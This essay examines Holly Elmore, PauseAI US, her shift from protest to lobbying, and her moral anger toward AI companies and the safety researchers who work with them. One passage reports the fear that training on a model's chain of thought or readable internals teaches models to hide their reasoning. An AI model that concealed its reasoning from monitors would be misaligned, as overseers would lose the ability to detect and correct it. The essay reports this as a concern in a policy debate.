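# Holly Elmore's case for moral anger in AI safety advocacy

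## Holly Elmore, PauseAI US and the move from street protest to lobbying

Holly Elmore is an American activist and the executive director of PauseAI US, a nonprofit that campaigns for an international treaty to halt the development of more powerful artificial intelligence. She thinks that AI could kill everyone, and that people who believe this should show moral anger at the companies building it. Her call for moral anger has brought her into conflict with much of the AI safety community, the researchers, funders and advocates who work on preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. She came out of that community, and she largely criticizes habits it formed before most of the public had heard of the problem.

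### The AI safety community

Many of the community's members came from two older groups, effective altruism (EA) and the rationalist community. EA is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and it funded AI safety work early on. The rationalist community, centered on the website LessWrong, values careful reasoning and took up AI risk early, following the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both groups treated the danger mainly as the technical problem of "alignment", or how to build an AI that would not come into conflict with people even if it were powerful enough to win.

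Elmore says she asked early on why nobody took AI risk to the public. In an interview with Liron Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she recalled being told that the idea was too weird and would make the community look bad. In an early 2024 interview with The Inside View, *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she described the old view that anyone who warned politicians would sound crazy and lose whatever influence they had. The remaining options were to do technical research and to influence the people building AI.

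Both led to the AI companies, which own the most capable models, the ones safety researchers want to study, and make the decisions those researchers hope to improve. Elmore remembers people debating whether it was acceptable to work at the big laboratories, and the reply that if the laboratories were going ahead anyway, they had better have safety teams. She now says that technical safety researchers either work for AI companies or depend entirely on their permission to examine models. That is too sweeping, since anyone can study models released for download, but the companies do control access to their unreleased systems.

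### Elmore's route into the issue

Elmore earned a doctorate in evolutionary biology at Harvard, where she also spent years organising for EA, and then studied wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, a think tank. She had known the arguments about AI for about a decade without working on them. The release of ChatGPT persuaded her that the problem was more urgent than she had thought. She reasoned that if developers had got as far as natural language mostly by adding computing power, there was probably no other major barrier to much stronger systems.

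In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and polls found that most American adults liked the idea. Elmore thought this removed the community's reason for avoiding the public. She started work on the issue that April, expecting her peers to join in, but found them much less keen than she was. She writes in *Holly Elmore*, a profile by the Future of Life Institute, that she had seen an approach "that wasn't being tried".

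Her estimate of the danger has since risen. When Shapira pressed her for a probability of catastrophe, she said 50 to 60%, but added that she does not really think in such numbers and would find the risk intolerable even if humanity got lucky.

### The 2023 argument for going to the public

Elmore set out her strategy in *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public* (2023), an essay addressed to effective altruists. It distinguishes an "inside game", in which people work within the system they want to change, from an "outside game", in which they pressure it from outside. She wrote that AI safety had developed almost only an inside game because for years nothing else had been possible.

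Elmore's model was animal welfare. The Humane League presses food companies for reforms and also holds protests. Members of more radical groups, such as Direct Action Everywhere, might break into a factory farm at night, take animals out and film what they find. That prospect gives companies a reason to make voluntary welfare commitments. Elmore expected something similar in AI. ARC, a research organisation that wanted to evaluate AI companies' models for danger, had to worry that the companies would refuse it access. She suggested that with enough outside pressure, they might beg ARC to evaluate them.

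Elmore thought the public was ready for a pause. In the week after the open letter, a YouGov poll of American adults found 58 to 61% in favour of one, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and got 51%. In August 2023 another survey found 82% agreeing that AI development should go slowly and deliberately. Elmore also saw an advantage in the slowness of regulation, which people usually hold against it. Under American environmental law, federal bodies must assess the effects of certain projects before building them, and an assessment takes 3.4 years on average. If dangerous AI might be five years away, a similar delay would be very welcome.

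The essay's historical evidence is weaker. Elmore cited the campaigns against slavery, for women's suffrage and for the prohibition of alcohol. Because these campaigns all won the laws they wanted (prohibition only for a time), they don't show how often advocacy succeeds. Elmore granted that causes are hard to prove in such cases, but argued instead that the stakes are so high, and so few people were doing this work, that even a small chance of making the difference would justify it.

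She used "pause" to mean a global, indefinite moratorium on developing frontier models, the most advanced ones, until it is safe to proceed. She preferred this to a subtler demand for practical reasons. "Align AI" takes too long to explain, and "regulate AI" could mean almost anything, while "pause AI" is hard to misread in a harmful way. It also shifts the burden of proof to companies, which would have to show that their product is safe before building it. She believed governments could enforce a pause because only a few developers could afford to train frontier models and nearly all of them bought their chips from Nvidia.

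Some people sympathetic to a pause wanted to save it for the last safe moment, when researchers could learn most from models just short of the dangerous kind. Elmore thought this was hopeless because nobody knows when that moment will come, winning support takes an unpredictable amount of time, and a pause that starts so late leaves no margin if someone breaks it. She told The Inside View that the plan was like braking just before a cliff whose edge you cannot see.

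She took two other objections more seriously. The first was that the issue could become politicised. If Donald Trump adopted the slogan, she wrote, his opponents might turn against the policy overnight. She saw no way to rule that out and recommended a broad coalition as partial protection. The second was "hardware overhang". A pause would limit the computing power developers may use for training, but they could keep improving their algorithms, which are harder to police. Whoever next combined the better algorithms with more computing power might get a sudden jump in AI ability, possibly to a dangerous level. Elmore accepted that this could in principle make a pause too risky, and mentioned raising the limit in scheduled, controlled steps as one remedy. She expected the time gained for safety research to outweigh this risk, though she did not try to calculate it.

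In 2023, Elmore offered the outside game as a complement to the work of insiders. She already warned in the essay that safety researchers who depend on AI companies for a salary may come to see things the companies' way. She has since gone much further, telling Shapira that nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic, an AI company that many safety researchers have joined.

### PauseAI US

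Two organisations use the name PauseAI. According to Goldman's (2026) Fortune report, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Joep Meindertsma founded the first in Utrecht in May 2023, and it grew into an international network. The second, Elmore's PauseAI US, is a California nonprofit that PauseAI lists as registered on 24 January 2024. It is the movement's American branch, but Elmore describes it in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* as "a separate legal entity from the other PauseAIs".

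PauseAI US and the global PauseAI organisation have grown further apart. In 2026, da Rui and Fournes wrote in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the American group had a different leadership and a different approach. Around the beginning of September, the global organisation publicly withdrew its support for Elmore's leadership in a statement titled *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, objecting to attacks on people's character.

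Both organisations want a binding international treaty. PauseAI US asks for one that would stop frontier development until representative oversight is in place and the work can continue safely. Elmore and most of the leadership fear human extinction above all, but the coalition also includes artists worried about copyright, actors who want control over their digital likenesses, climate activists and campaigners against deepfakes. PauseAI US describes its members as Americans "of all political affiliations". The idea is that a halt would help with all these concerns, so people can join without agreeing on which matters most.

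PauseAI US is small. Elmore's fundraising appeal for 2026 listed three staff and a projected budget of $440,000, and set a target of $1 million. Volunteers run the local groups, and the recruiting notice *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders* lists a commitment of five to ten hours a week. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) calls grassroots groups "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates used to run such a group and is hardly neutral, but the global PauseAI's accounts also suggest that money is short. Da Rui and Fournes say it spent under $600,000 in three years across more than fifteen countries.

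### How the protests worked

Elmore builds a protest around two demands. The "big ask" is always to pause AI. The "small ask" changes with the occasion and gives the protest a target in the news. Her first protest, outside Meta's building in San Francisco, was about the company releasing its language models for anyone to download. The organisers called this "irreversible proliferation", since a company cannot recall a model once people have copies. jacobjacob, in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, dates the protest to 29 September 2023. Elmore counted 25 people there.

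The next protest, in a San Francisco park, was one of seven around the world before the British government's AI Safety Summit that November. Its small ask was that the summit stick to safety and not drift into promoting innovation. It drew less press than the Meta protest, which had brought in almost more journalists than Elmore could handle. She was unsure why, but told The Inside View that a crowd outside a company's door makes an easier story than a crowd in a park addressing a meeting in another country. Many reporters also already had things they wanted to write about Meta. Partly for that reason, she chose OpenAI as her next target, and the group gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters in February 2024. People later disputed how that protest had been framed. That May, according to PauseAI, the United States was one of thirteen countries that held coordinated protests before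 another summit in Seoul.

Elmore wanted to answer sensible outsiders who might ask why, if AI is so dangerous, no one is in the street. She has called that absence a "missing mood". She did not expect two dozen people to threaten a company's business. Some of her peers felt that a thin crowd looks weak and that it would be better not to start. Small numbers bothered her less because, she said, everything she had organised began small and grew. She considered the early San Francisco protests "big news items" for their size. By its own count, the global PauseAI has since drawn larger crowds, including 300 people in London.

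PauseAI US forbids violence and illegal civil disobedience. Two early PauseAI activists who wanted to break the law went on to found a separate group, Stop AI, in 2024. Elmore told Goldman that she had "kicked them out". The ban on violence came under scrutiny in April 2026, after someone tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had posted 34 messages on the global PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and said that he had never been a member and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence. Elmore pointed out that PauseAI US organises elsewhere.

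### The move to Washington

When the news broke, Elmore was on her way to Washington for PauseAI US's first national conference on grassroots lobbying, an event that shows how far the group's work had shifted. The group had invited volunteers from across the country to attend from 11 to 14 April 2026. According to the announcement, *PauseCon US*, the programme would begin with a full day of training. On the Monday, volunteers would meet the offices of their own members of Congress and then protest outside the Capitol, with Tuesday kept free for further meetings. The group billed the protest in advance as its largest ever and promised that it would be lawful and respectful, with a permit from the Capitol Police. Goldman's article, published two days afterwards, gives no attendance figure. One participant wrote in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* that they came away with a more favourable view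 of the group's approach and admired local organisers who kept following up with their representatives.

Elmore still lived in Berkeley that April but moved to Washington within a few months. She told Shapira, who is a member of PauseAI US, that she had founded the organisation expecting to spend much of her time protesting directly against the industry, but that protest had become a smaller part of the job.

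Other groups have taken up the street protests. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* notes that Elmore spoke at the Stop the AI Race protest in March 2026, but it was not a PauseAI US event. The walkout in 50 American cities on 20 October 2026 was not one either. Irreplaceable, a new nonprofit founded by climate activists and by civil rights and union leaders, organised it, and about two dozen people turned up outside OpenAI, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

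The case for lobbying starts from the fact that a favourable poll does not oblige politicians to act. Da Rui and Fournes describe a member of the European Parliament, Saskia Bricmont, who agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. They argue that a legislator in that position needs to hear from voters who will remember the issue at the next election, and that the number of letters matters more than how well written they are. PauseAI US reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails, but these figures measure effort and give little indication of whether any lawmaker changed position.

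Elmore believes that most of the work of persuading the public is done. She estimates that 60 to 80% of Americans support the group's platform, depending on the question, but lack a way to make Congress notice. She therefore wants the organisation, and herself, to be close to the people who would have to vote for a pause. "We're really focused on those quality contacts with elected officials now," she told Shapira.

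## Why Elmore thinks politeness toward AI companies is a moral failure

Elmore thinks it is wrong to treat AI companies, and the safety researchers who get along with them, as colleagues who happen to disagree. In her view, these people are putting everyone's life at risk or making excuses for those who do. PauseAI US promised a respectful protest at the Capitol, and volunteers who want a lawmaker's vote have good reason to be civil, but Elmore sees no such reason when talking to the companies or these researchers.

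Elmore used to worry more about the opposite fault. In June 2022, the year before she took up AI, some effective altruists were running for office, and others feared that campaigning would make people defend their side instead of looking for the truth. Elmore (2022), in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a running thread of short posts, suggested a firmer line between "discourse", which should "stay pure from politics", and "interventions" such as running for office. She wrote that people working on campaigns should perhaps stay out of the movement's debates about itself. Even then, she objected to staying silent to protect reputation. When Stefan Schubert replied that politics might make some arguments taboo, she answered that effective altruism owed its influence to frank discussion.

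### The missing mood

The economist Bryan Caplan popularized the phrase "missing mood" in a 2016 blog post, *Missing Moods*. He suggested comparing the mood of a view's actual supporters with the mood that reasonable supporters would have. Someone who reluctantly backs a war, for example, should feel sorrow for the innocent people it will kill. If the war's supporters are cheerful, that is a reason to doubt how carefully they have thought about it.

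Elmore applies the same test to AI. Someone who believes a company may well kill everyone should at least not feel warm toward it. "It should hurt to work with AI companies," she wrote in June 2025, even for a person with an important reason to do so.

Elmore cites the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 bestseller by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. PauseAI US held launch events for the book in about four American cities. She expected at least as much excitement on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded and which still hosts his essays on rationality. Instead, she told Shapira, people there seemed more excited about critiques of the book written in their own language. When she asked whether it wasn't good that he was getting the word out, they would say, "Yeah, I guess." She decided that saving the world had never really been their goal, and left.

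Shapira, who shared Elmore's disappointment, reported that the LessWrong team thought the book was great but said that the site exists to bring out new ideas and that its readers already knew Yudkowsky's case. This is a reasonable explanation of why the team did not promote the book, though it doesn't explain the mood of individual users. Still, people who have known an argument for ten years may well be less excited than newcomers when it is published as a book.

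Calm is strong evidence of insincerity only if sincere people are rarely calm. To use invented numbers, suppose that 100 people say AI might kill everyone, and 70 of them mean it. If 60% of the sincere people and 90% of the insincere people seem calm, then 42 of the calm people are sincere and 27 are not. The chance that a calm person is sincere is therefore 61%, compared with 70% for the whole group, so calm is only weak evidence of insincerity. If instead only 10% of the sincere people seem calm, and the insincere people are unchanged, then 7 of the calm people are sincere and 27 are not, and the chance drops to 21%. Elmore's inference depends on something like the second case.

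The first seems more realistic. Some people are even-tempered, and others have found a way to live with a fear they can do little about. Elmore herself told Shapira that she was "loving" Washington, and nobody doubts that she means what she says about AI. Shapira is a harder case for her. He belongs to her organisation, yet by his own account he gushes about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and invests in AI stocks such as Google. Elmore told him that the investing was "playing with fire" but did not accuse him of insincerity. When he asked whether she was going easy on him because they had known each other for a few years, she said that could be happening.

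She was less gentle with Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long, detailed newsletter on AI and puts the chance of doom at about 70%. Elmore complains that he gushes about Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and gets upset when it goes down for maintenance. She thinks this teaches his readers that they can love a product they expect to kill them. Shapira objected that Mowshowitz repeatedly tells a large audience how dangerous AI is. Elmore replied that the heads of AI companies have given high estimates of doom too. She has a point, since people can give a high estimate without giving anything up.

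In *Zvi's Mic Works!*, an early 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz said that he deliberately tries to be entertaining because nobody could get through so much text every week if it were always grave. His tone is therefore a poor guide to what he feels. He also drops it at times, as when he condemned Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, in the same episode for using what it could read inside a model as a training signal. He fears that this teaches models to hide what they are thinking, said that it "gets everybody killed", and praised an employee who had quit over it.

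### Fear of losing legitimacy, or objectivity

Elmore attributes the missing mood mostly to fear. On 13 June 2025, she wrote that EA had "a serious courage problem". She said she could accept people having a different theory of how to make AI safe, but she was disappointed by the fear she saw in their eyes at the thought of opposing AI companies, or of losing "legitimacy" by not being associated with them. She wrote that many of them cared more about belonging to a tech elite than about what happens to the world.

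Two of the replies are better evidence than what Elmore saw in people's eyes, because they came from people with direct experience. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that he had struggled with this himself, especially while working there. He thought that money, status and peer pressure had strong effects even "on people who think they are unaffected". Esben Kran, a technical researcher who works with the companies when it improves safety, said that policy professionals were terrified of mentioning extinction or a pause. Kran warned those who plan to speak up after gaining power that nobody will listen to them if they had no opinions on the way there.

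Silence can also come from disagreement. Another commenter, Denkenberger, guessed that most effective altruists and rationalists would oppose a pause because they think it would increase the overall risk, and named the researcher Carl Shulman as an example. Elmore answered that Shulman had told her he meant only unilateral pauses. Denkenberger then quoted Shulman, who had called a binding agreement among the great powers "much more suitable" but had also said that a pause would do far more good later than now. Denkenberger asked whether any poll showed how common such views were in the community, and Elmore did not cite one.

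Some people gave Elmore a more respectable reason for staying away from protests. They said that persuading others might damage their own judgment. Elmore (2024), in *Scouts need soldiers for their work to be worth anything*, described people shaking with fear at the idea of being photographed next to an "unnuanced" sign. They told her that they wanted to be scouts, not soldiers. The terms come from Julia Galef's book *The Scout Mindset*, where the scout tries to draw an accurate map and the soldier defends a position. Elmore replied that armies send out scouts to win battles, and that a map is worth nothing if nobody acts on it. She compared protesters to the bednets that charities hand out against malaria. In her view, people should work through the foreseeable problems with either one in advance, but protesters are no use if they hesitate.

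This broke only partly with her 2022 proposal. She still kept thinking apart from campaigning, but now held that one person could do both in turn. She had designed her protests as a scout and attended them as a soldier, and reported that she was "not mindkilled", the rationalist term for losing one's reason to politics. But she had experienced some of the drift that the reluctant scouts were worried about. Before the OpenAI protest of February 2024, she confused the company's charter with its usage policy in a press release. She wrote afterwards that hearing herself repeat the mistake had half convinced her that OpenAI had violated its charter, a much more serious matter. She was horrified when she noticed, and corrected it.

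In June 2026, while writing a blog post a day, Elmore republished the essay and attacked the ideal of detachment more directly. Elmore (2026) summed up *Fuck The Epistemics*, posted on 23 June, by calling "good epistemics", the community's phrase for sound habits of reasoning, a "dog whistle" that means "coming from the right background and sharing our frame". Two days later she posted *Decoupling is wrong*. Decoupling is the habit of judging a claim apart from its context, and she qualified the title with the subtitle "Depending on the context". In 2022 she had wanted to keep politics out of the community's discussions, but by 2026 she thought its rules for discussion were partly a test of who belonged.

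The commenter taoburga had already given a good answer to the scout essay in 2024, arguing that other people had investigated just as thoroughly and reached a different conclusion. They feared that a pause would let China get ahead, drive AI companies to countries with weaker safeguards, or make AI a partisan issue. If they are right, they have no reason to be angry that companies haven't paused, so their lack of anger is not a failing. But taoburga granted that many people dismiss PauseAI merely because they find it "cringe". Michael Dickens, replying to the same essay, admitted to cringing at footage of a PauseAI protest and said he would hate to take part in one, though he considered such protests among the most valuable things anyone could do at the time. Elmore's charge of timidity is strongest against people like this, who share her conclusion but don't protest.

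### Friendship as a form of capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Elmore illustrates it with a bank inspector who has an office in the bank and whose friends all work there. He still wants to prevent the worst, but he sees the bank's employees as his partners in doing so. She believes the same thing has happened to the AI safety community with Anthropic, the friend with the most power and the most to offer. She told Shapira that what Mowshowitz does is informal but fits "the definition of regulatory capture".

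Her evidence comes from a week in early 2026 when a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon escalated. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's demand to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Mowshowitz sided firmly with the company. In *AI #158*, an issue of his newsletter, he called that week "the worst week I have had in quite a while, maybe ever". The same week, as Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported, Anthropic overhauled its responsible scaling policy (RSP), its published commitments on what safeguards its models need as they become more capable. It dropped its promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe. Elmore says she asked Mowshowitz when he would write about this, and that he answered, "When they have a minute to breathe." Only Elmore has reported the remark. She took it to mean that he saw himself as on Anthropic's team.

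Mowshowitz remembers the quarrel differently. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Elmore had accused him of not being angry at Anthropic for domestic surveillance, even though Anthropic was refusing to carry it out, at great risk to itself. He and the host, Nathan Labenz, also spent about fourteen minutes of that episode discussing the change to the RSP, so he did not avoid the subject for long.

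Calm toward some companies but not others would still be better evidence for Elmore than a cheerful tone, because an even-tempered person should be calm about everything. Mowshowitz is not always calm. In *AI #161 Part 2*, from the spring of 2026, he wrote that OpenAI had "successfully stole most of the company from its nonprofit". If he is harder on OpenAI than on Anthropic, the reason could be friendship, but it could also be his opinion of the two companies. He thinks that Anthropic's way of giving Claude a good character is more likely to work than its rivals' methods, and that humanity's odds are better if Anthropic is the one to try. Someone who believed that would go easier on Anthropic even if they knew no one there.

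He has also recommended PauseAI US to donors two years in a row and printed Elmore's criticisms of him in his newsletter because he wanted to keep her perspective in view. Someone captured by the AI companies would be unlikely to raise money for a group trying to stop their work.

Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, the site Elmore accuses of a missing mood, but he shares some of her suspicion of AI companies and also worries about capture. In the same spring issue, Mowshowitz quoted him on the OpenAI Foundation's plan to spend at least $1 billion over the next year on causes such as curing diseases. Habryka suspected "opposition-capture", in which AI companies do real good and get "immunity from critics" in return.

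### Who should pay for hurt feelings

In *Real kindness* (June 2026), Elmore writes that when she tells someone that building AI is wrong, she is supposed to soften the criticism, say that it isn't their fault, make it easy for them to change and congratulate them endlessly. If she doesn't, others threaten to turn against PauseAI because she was "mean". She thinks this puts the burden on the wrong person, since the other person is the one endangering people. Real kindness, she writes, means caring about the welfare of others, which is not the same as being pleasant and sometimes requires bravery.

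The essay names nobody, but Mowshowitz had told her something similar earlier in the year, that her reactions were likely to make him do less of what she wanted. He called this an observation, not a threat. Elmore's essay is about who should bear the discomfort of criticism, and she has a good case on that point. A person who is doing something terrible has no right to be told so gently. But he can still stop listening, whether or not he has any right to. Her case also assumes that the criticism is correct. If she has misjudged someone, as Mowshowitz thinks she misjudged him, then the hurt feelings are a harm she has caused.

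### Practising refusal

Elmore doesn't believe that people can enjoy the models now and get serious when the danger is greater. Shapira praised Mowshowitz for objecting when companies train a model on its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), which can make that reasoning deceptive. Elmore answered that Mowshowitz had then wanted to use the model anyway, and was "weakening his muscle" for acting on his own warnings. She has the same complaint about tests for dangerous abilities. If a test finds something horrible and everyone keeps using the model, she thinks the test may do more harm than good, because it gives the impression that someone is dealing with the problem. She limits her own use of language models and never lets them write for her.

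She holds governments to the same rule. Shortly before the interview, the White House had stepped in to stop Anthropic from offering its new model, Fable, within days of its release. Shapira thought Fable was probably doing more good than harm, since it would help defenders find security flaws. He didn't want to give up the benefits of a gamble that had paid off, however reckless it had been. Elmore answered that a few days without a disaster proved little, and that surviving many rounds of Russian roulette doesn't make the next one safe. "The way that we learn to turn around is by turning around now," she said. Shapira partly agreed, comparing the intervention to refusing a drinker another glass even though he might have been able to drive home.

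Elmore gave no evidence that refusing a fairly safe model makes a country readier to refuse a dangerous one. The Fable case did show doubters that the government can stop a release. But early refusals could use up goodwill that a later pause would need, as Shulman feared.

### Fitting anger and useful anger

In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan argues that anger can be apt even if, as angry campaigners are often told, it hurts their cause. Roughly, anger is apt when someone has committed a moral wrong and the anger is in proportion to it. When apt anger would make things worse, victims of injustice have to choose between feeling it and doing what would help them, and Srinivasan considers having to make that choice a further injustice. She was writing about oppression such as racism, but Elmore makes much the same complaint in *Real kindness*.

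Elmore's anger is justified or not depending on whether building advanced AI is morally wrong or only a mistake. Her case is strong against a developer who thinks advanced AI has a serious chance of killing everyone and builds it without their consent. It is weaker against someone who has concluded, after honest and careful thought, that their work lowers the risk, and weaker still against a journalist who likes the product.

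People don't have to show their anger, even when it is apt. A researcher might be furious with Anthropic but stay polite because he thinks politeness will achieve more. He doesn't lack anger, so to call his politeness a moral failure, Elmore would have to show that open anger works better.

Elmore defends her anger both as deserved and as effective, without distinguishing the two. She told Shapira she was angry at Mowshowitz because he seemed to care more about unfair criticism than about being part of the problem. She also defends harsh words as her best chance of shaking people out of their excuses. But she admits to saying "a lot of things with more anger than would be necessary", and doesn't claim to have calculated her posts for impact. That admission alone doesn't settle whether the anger was deserved. Deserved anger also has to be in proportion, though, and Elmore said in the same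 interview that she hadn't strongly disapproved of Mowshowitz in particular, and she would have said the same to Shapira.

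## Whether to shame people who work for AI companies

Elmore is harsher on people who take jobs at AI companies than on writers who merely like the products. She criticises these employees in callouts, in which she publicly attacks a named person's morals for joining, working for or excusing an AI company. She says this phase of her work began in November 2025, when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic and she called him a "sellout".

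Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, where he wrote about how advanced AI might go wrong. He then joined Anthropic to help design Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. He took the job even though he saw a double-digit percentage chance that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that Anthropic itself might well cause this, that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and that a wiser world would not let any company try.

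### The case for working inside

Insider influence is the strategy of making AI safer by working within AI companies or staying on good terms with them. The argument for it is that someone who takes a job at an AI company does good if they prevent more harm than they add, compared with whoever would otherwise hold the job. A careful researcher could do good even at a bad company, if the next candidate would have cared less about safety.

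Carlsmith also thinks that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A leading developer can study the most capable models and publish what it learns, show the public when models behave alarmingly, and support regulation. He believes Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that the benefits outweigh its part in speeding up the race. He is less sure of this than he would like, and is wary of counting on Anthropic to act well when doing so would cripple its business.

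But his decision doesn't depend on Anthropic being good overall. He writes that, by default, a new employee strengthens whatever the employer is already doing, so joining a harmful company does harm. Some people can be exceptions because of the work they do, and he thinks some of Anthropic's safety researchers would be, even if the company were harmful overall.

Evan Hubinger (evhub), one of the researchers he names, had helped draft Anthropic's RSP and defended the idea in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Hubinger welcomed pause advocacy for building public support but complained that it lacked a coherent policy. He thought an RSP offered one, since it commits a company to test its models for dangerous abilities and, if it finds any before the matching safeguards are ready, to stop until they are. He didn't think such policies were all the world needed, but if they worked, someone inside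 Anthropic could help bring about a pause.

### Elmore's answer

In 2016 Elmore favoured putting safety-minded people into OpenAI, while it was small enough for them to shape its culture. She thinks that chance had gone by the time ChatGPT came out, when the companies had a valuable product and were racing each other. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) told people at the leading companies to quit. She wrote that one new employee can't steer a company of a thousand that answers to investors, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way". She pointed to OpenAI, which in 2024 had disbanded its team working on how to control superintelligent AI.

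A reader, Jason, asked what would happen if effective altruists left AI companies in large numbers and less careful people replaced them. Elmore answered that almost nothing would change at the companies. If she is right, the insiders are preventing very little harm, but the companies wouldn't become safer if they left. Her practical case for quitting therefore depends mostly on what people do afterwards, and she expects them to speak out. In her view, the real damage these jobs do is that employees, people who hope to be hired and their friends hold back from criticising the companies.

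Carlsmith's essay gives the least detail on whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere. He says much of his uncertainty is about this question but declines to explain his thinking. One critical reader suggested that he could lobby for an international treaty instead. He does address the worry that working at Anthropic would keep him from speaking freely. He and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and he says he would treat losing the freedom to write as a strong reason to leave. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to Elmore, wrote that working at an AI company can give people more expertise and a better platform for talking about the danger.

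Jason also suggested precautions for people who take these jobs anyway, such as living well below their salary, keeping friends outside the company and publicly stating what would make them leave. Carlsmith planned to stay financially comfortable even if he left or Anthropic's shares lost their value. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he would take shares at all, when he might one day have to judge that training Claude further was unsafe. Carlsmith wrote that if he came to think the job was a mistake, he would aspire to admit it and leave, but he did not name any act by Anthropic that would convince him of that.

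### The "Anthropic defense"

In *Holly's basilisk*, Elmore calls the insiders' reasoning the "Anthropic Defense," echoing the Nuremberg defendants' claim that they were just following orders. The defense is that "the counterfactual made me do it," since China or a worse company would build advanced AI if Anthropic didn't. She told Shapira that people who argue this way can make the counterfactual whatever they need it to be.

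Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else may build it anyway, and he warns that people can easily abuse this argument. It is also hard to check, as his own reasoning shows. The AI industry looks worse to him when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he points out that this depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Nobody knows what that would be, and someone who wants a job there has a reason to imagine them doing something worse.

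Elmore also relies on a counterfactual when she says that insiders would achieve more outside AI companies. The comparison with Nuremberg is also inexact, because a soldier who says he was following orders denies responsibility for the result, while Carlsmith accepts responsibility and claims that his choice improves it. Her objection is still a good reason to ask insiders for evidence. If someone would have taken the job whatever Anthropic did, they didn't decide by comparing the outcomes of working there and working elsewhere.

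### What became of Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic's RSP gave outsiders something they could check. Elmore told Shapira that Anthropic had "dropped those commitments twice", and that Hubinger had stayed regardless.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards, and promised to pause training if the safeguards fell behind. The second, from October 2024, reorganised the levels but kept a promise to pause. The third, from February 2026, dropped it. Carlsmith also lists complaints that Anthropic hadn't defined certain tests for warning signs by the time it trained ASL-3 models, and that it later narrowed its rules against model theft so they no longer covered theft by employees who already had access to the model. Hubinger has answered critics that the policy did specify thresholds for the next level,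 ASL-4, and that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 against them before release.

Elmore is therefore right about the most important change but overstates the earlier one. Her claim that Anthropic violated its commitments is harder to establish, because the policy included a procedure for amending it. Months before the third version, Carlsmith wrote that even revisions made by the proper procedure show the limits of voluntary policies. The change weakens Hubinger's argument more than Carlsmith's. A conditional pause is useful only if it still binds the company when stopping becomes expensive, and Anthropic was free to remove the condition. Carlsmith never relied on the RSP to justify his job.

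Another of Elmore's charges appears to be out of date. She told Shapira that Anthropic makes staff sign agreements not to disparage it. Carlsmith agrees that Anthropic was wrong to use secret agreements of this kind, but he wrote in 2025 that it had stopped using them and no longer enforced the old ones.

### What callouts are for

Elmore wants callouts to reach the person's conscience. She told Shapira that if she politely asks someone at Anthropic whether they have considered the danger, they will say they have been thinking about AI safety for ten years and recite the company's reasons. An insult might make them examine their own conscience. She expects good people to care more about what happens to the world than about being insulted.

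Elmore also wants jobs at AI companies to lose their prestige. Daniel Kokotajlo supported her in a reply to her 2025 post about courage, writing that the companies had "successfully made it cool to race forward" and uncool to say that doing so might well kill everyone. One reader of Carlsmith's essay felt good about his move because he was, the reader wrote, exceptionally thoughtful and altruistic. Elmore says she couldn't stand to see people congratulating him.

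She also wants to lower morale at Anthropic. She thinks hiring Carlsmith, whom many effective altruists admired, reassured the company's employees that they had made the right choice too, and that calling him a sellout spoiled this. She suspects, without offering evidence, that Anthropic sometimes changes its public statements to keep its staff happy. This fits poorly with her claim that insiders have no influence, because if Anthropic does make concessions to its employees, they have some power over it. Shapira suggested that recruits use this power by agreeing to join only if they could say publicly that someone should stop the company. Elmore said she wished people would do that.

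Some forum members want even harsher criticism. The comment *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AGI industry* argues that people who warn about abstract risks should also be willing to call those responsible evil, or they will look like hypocrites who don't believe their own warnings. This is close to Elmore's complaint about the missing mood.

Some evidence suggests that Elmore's callout of Carlsmith affected an onlooker. In *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry”*, she quotes Mordechai Rorvig, who interviewed her for FOOM Magazine. He had been somewhat sympathetic to Carlsmith, but her post made him ask whether he had been too forgiving. Onlookers may be a more promising audience than the targets. In the summary of a June 2026 post, *On callouts pt 2*, Elmore wrote that everyone she had called out had already made "a conscious deal with the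 devil". An insult is unlikely to change the mind of someone who chose so deliberately.

### Guesses about motives, and other objections

Shapira likes it when Elmore tells people that joining an AI company is wrong, but he objects when she makes claims about their motives. When the policy analyst Dean Ball joined OpenAI, she claimed that he would rather have gone to Anthropic. Shapira pointed out that she didn't know that. He thinks people in public debate should give each other the benefit of the doubt about motives, and that bad guesses distract from her moral point.

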